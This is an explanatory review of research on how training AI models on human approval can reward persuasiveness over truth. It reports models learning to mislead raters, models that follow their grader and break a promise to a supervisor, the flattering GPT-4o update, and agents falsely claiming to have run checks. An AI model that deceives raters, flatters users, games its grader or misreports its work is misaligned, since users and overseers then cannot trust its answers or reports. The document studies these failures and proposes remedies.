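Bond and DePaulo's figures for human speakers can illustrate the problem. Suppose the share of people who believe a statement is an average plus two independent parts. One part is credibility, with a standard deviation of 11.58 points. The other is veracity, which adds 4.44 points if the statement is true and subtracts 4.44 if it is a lie. If someone selects statements by how often people believe them, each part contributes to the gain roughly in proportion to its variance:

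11.58² / (11.58² + 4.44²) = 134.1 / 153.8 = 87%

About 87% of the gain in belief therefore comes from credibility and 13% from truth. If a developer kept only the most believed tenth of statements, the average share of people believing them would rise from 57% to about 79%. About 19 of those 22 points would come from credibility.

Selection would still favor true statements, because they need less credibility to be selected. If half the original statements were true, about 80% of the selected ones would be. But the selected lies would be much harder to catch. People would believe about 77% of them, compared with 79% of the selected truths, so the gap would shrink from 9 points to about 2.

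The calculation assumes that credibility follows a bell curve and is unrelated to whether a statement is true. It also covers only one round of selection, whereas training repeats the process and can produce answers unlike any in the original set. Using only a few raters per statement would make the selection less effective but would not change the 87%.

The credibility figure is disputed. In the round-robin data that Levine, Daiku and Masip analyzed, credibility had a standard deviation of 8 points, which would lower the 87% to 76%. In the Miami videos, individual statements varied by about 10 points, but judges believed truths only 2 points more often than lies, which would raise the 87% to 99%. Whether credibility belongs to the speaker or the statement doesn't matter here, because a developer selects individual outputs. A more important caveat is that all these figures come from people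 judging other people. Raters of AI outputs can sometimes run the code or look up the answer, so the truth of an output has more influence on their ratings.

### Direct tests of approval against correctness

Wen and colleagues had people judge outputs from two small models before and after training. One model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers tried training it with a specialized reward model, based on ratings of similar arguments, and with a general one, based on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. The other model wrote programs, and they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests because their raters also relied on a few simple tests.

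| | Questions, general reward model | Questions, specialized reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 41%, 48% | 43%, 59% | 31%, 46% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | 47%, 70% | 41%, 65% | 30%, 48% |

Correctness barely changed, so the raters' error rate would have fallen if the extra approvals had gone to right outputs. In programming, approval and errors both rose by about 14 points, so nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs. With the specialized reward model, raters approved fewer right answers than before.

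Some wrong programs passed every test the raters wrote but failed most of the full set of tests. Raters' verdicts on programs also correlated more strongly with each other (.63) than with correctness (.49), so agreement among raters was weak evidence that they were right.

As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards based on true correctness. Correctness improved, and raters' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards.

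Later work seriously weakened the question-answering results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that the reward model never received the passage. The model answering the questions received only the beginning of it during training, and in about 87% of cases this was too little to determine the answer. Training under these conditions can hardly teach a model to answer correctly, though it can teach it to sound correct. In the selection calculation, this means that truth had almost no influence on the score, so nearly all the gain had to come from credibility.

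Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, instead of stagnating while the reward climbed. Their follow-up only partly supports their conclusion that the missing text caused the whole original problem. When they cut the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the model didn't learn to answer correctly, but accuracy may have stopped falling because of the newer model or the reasoning step.

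Wen's team replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They argued that cutting long texts is common in training, and that a reward model without the passage imitates raters who have no time to check it. Some raters do judge answers without checking the passage, but this doesn't explain why the model answering the questions also lacked it. The original paper had presented its setup as standard practice.

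The programming result holds up better. The training setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. The reward came from two simple tests, not human ratings, so the result shows that training on a weak check can produce work that also fools people. The critics did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often raters would accept the corrected model's wrong answers.

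*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that misleading language can also increase with approval. More than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating after training on feedback. On political questions, weasel words rose by 9.8%, empty rhetoric by 6.1%, and unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) by about 4% each. These increases are in the wording of answers and don't show whether people believed more false answers.

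### Models that follow their grader

A model might learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, which is a more general strategy than adopting a convincing style. This is hard to detect because the model behaves just like one that follows its developer whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model follows its grader by training copies of the model on invented documents. For example, one copy's documents stated that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones, while the other copy's documents stated the reverse. If each copy uses the quotation marks that its documents said the grader preferred, the model is following the grader.

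They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions followed the grader more often when its preferences conflicted with those of users or leadership. The models' choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

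| What the documents stated | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The top row shows that the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. From the bottom row alone, the late version would seem more honest than the early one. Good behavior in a test is therefore weak evidence of sincerity if the model can tell what the test rewards.

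The evidence comes from one training run, and the increase was clear on only some of the tasks. When Højmark and colleagues tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a particular party, it mostly identified the right party, but on three of four evaluations it wrongly indicated that a model trained to please users slightly favored the grader. Such an error would matter less when comparing versions of o3, since all of them went through the same procedure.

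o3's graders in this run were automated, so the experiment doesn't show that training on human approval has the same effect. It does make it more plausible that a model could learn to give raters what they want, including when that differs from what the developer wants.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it days later because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

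OpenAI also relied partly on user approval when it decided to release the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release checks tested for flattery, and the company went ahead. It later called this the wrong decision.

This is good evidence that user approval can be a misleading training signal in a real product. It doesn't show how much of the problem the thumbs-up data caused, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. OpenAI also published no figures on how often the model endorsed false claims.

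The case provides even less evidence about whether the model was sincere. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". That fairly describes how they read, but it doesn't establish that the model internally represented a user's plan as bad while praising it. A model can learn to praise every plan without assessing it.

### Rankings that adjust for style

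Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by users' preferences, using the same formula that reward models commonly use. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the ranking's operators added a term for style:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(difference in model strength + effect of difference in style)))

The style term covers length, headers, bold text and lists. Fitting it together with the models' strengths estimates how well each model would do if its answers matched its rival's in length and formatting. Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.019 to 0.031 for the formatting features. If the coefficients are per standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of comparisons between equally strong models. The adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th,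 while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the adjustment to emoji and tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but other differences between the answers may explain much of this. When the analysis also included length and formatting, the coefficient for a very positive tone was about an eighth of the coefficient for length.

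Both analyses are observational. A longer answer may win because it contains a useful explanation, in which case adjusting for length removes some real quality. Tone labels have a similar problem. LMArena's example of a "very negative" answer is blunt because it corrects a user's false premise that Egypt had been transported across the Golden Gate Bridge.

An adjusted ranking also still measures preferences. It can show that users favor long answers, but not whether the answers are true or whether a model's stated confidence is sincere. A wrong answer that persuades people with a plausible argument keeps its advantage because the formula doesn't adjust for plausibility.

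Developers also have a reason to choose models that score well in these rankings. In April 2025, LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that one of its entries was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", as Willison quotes it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that some companies could test several private versions and choose which scores to disclose, and that one company tested 27. Even if all 27 were equally good, the best score would be about two standard errors too high by luck alone.

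In October 2026, Arena added a measure that is more relevant to honesty, the Alignment Index. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena uses it to look for failures such as unauthorized actions, false attribution and "deceptive completion" in real sessions with AI agents. In 90,000 sessions with 27 models, Arena found that even leading models sometimes claimed to have performed checks that they hadn't. A record of the agent's actions can show that such a claim is false, however convincing it sounds, but it can't show why the agent made the claim.

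### Changing the rating task or changing the raters

The table also uses the selection calculation to compare remedies, keeping the spread in credibility at 11.58 points and changing only the raters' accuracy. It assumes that people's true ability to judge has a standard deviation of 3 points, toward the upper end of the range the evidence supports. The last row uses the 75% accuracy of judges with useful background information.

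| Raters | Accuracy | Share of the gain that comes from truth |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | 54% | 13% |
| Most confident tenth | 55% | 16% |
| Best tenth on a test of 20 statements | 56% | 20% |
| Best tenth on a test of 400 statements | 58% | 35% |
| Typical, with useful background information | 75% | 82% |

Choosing confident raters would barely improve the accuracy of the judgments. Testing raters for accuracy and keeping the best would help somewhat, but the test would have to be very long, because differences in scores on a short test are mostly due to luck. These findings come from lie detection, and raters may differ much more in technical knowledge, so people who can't program still shouldn't be judging code.

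The human study by Wen and colleagues suggests that screening raters isn't enough even then. They kept 35 of the 45 people they hired to judge answers and 10 of 20 programmers, dropping those who were careless or inaccurate. After the models' training, the error rate still rose for 71% to 90% of the remaining raters, depending on the task. In question answering, raters also accepted more wrong answers with complete confidence. The flaws in the training setup don't undermine this point, since the raters still had to judge the persuasive wrong answers it produced.

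Dropping inconsistent raters can change the results without making them more accurate. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that dropping them reversed the majority's judgment about harm for 18.6% of prompts. Without an independent standard, this result can't show which set of judgments was better.

Raters may not notice when a recorded preference isn't theirs. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between texts, and they missed 91% of the swaps. In a separate experiment with reward models, Wu found that corrupting between a sixth and a third of the preferences halved the strength of the reward signal but hardly changed the standard accuracy measure, so a developer relying on that measure could miss the damage.

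There is better evidence for giving graders the source. In the corrected question-answering experiment, accuracy reached 72% with the full passage and stayed near chance without it. That grader was automated, though, and people also need time to use the source. Wen's human raters had the passage but only three minutes to judge an answer about it, and most people would need about 15 minutes to read it. Chandna and colleagues' setup included a quicker check, in which software marked a quotation as verified only if it exactly matched the passage. This would catch invented quotations, one of the ways the original model had misled raters, but not real quotations taken out of context.

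The evidence for rating style separately from correctness is less direct. Training on true correctness worked better than training on imperfect approval, which is a reason to keep the two scores apart. But asking the same rater for two scores may not separate them, since people report fewer errors when an explanation sounds confident. It would be safer to get the correctness score from an answer key, a full set of tests or a specialist with time to check. Rewarding correctness alone isn't enough, though, because when Wen and colleagues did this with the reading questions, the model's explanations were generally unconvincing and often left raters unsure.

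Sampling many outputs and topics makes a developer less likely to generalize from an unusual case, though it doesn't make any single rating more accurate. In Højmark and colleagues' study, the grader's growing influence was obvious on short Python problems and uncertain on some longer ones, so a study using only one kind of task could have reached either conclusion.

Developers would expose the problem most directly by reporting how often raters accept false answers. With Wen and colleagues' specialized reward model, approval rose by 6 points while acceptance of wrong answers rose by 24. A developer who looked only at approval would have seen a modest improvement. To measure false acceptance, developers can mix questions with known answers into the ordinary rating work and report the results for right and wrong answers separately. This is harder for personal advice, where there is often no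 agreed right answer. OpenAI said personal advice had become a much more common use of ChatGPT by the time it withdrew the GPT-4o update.
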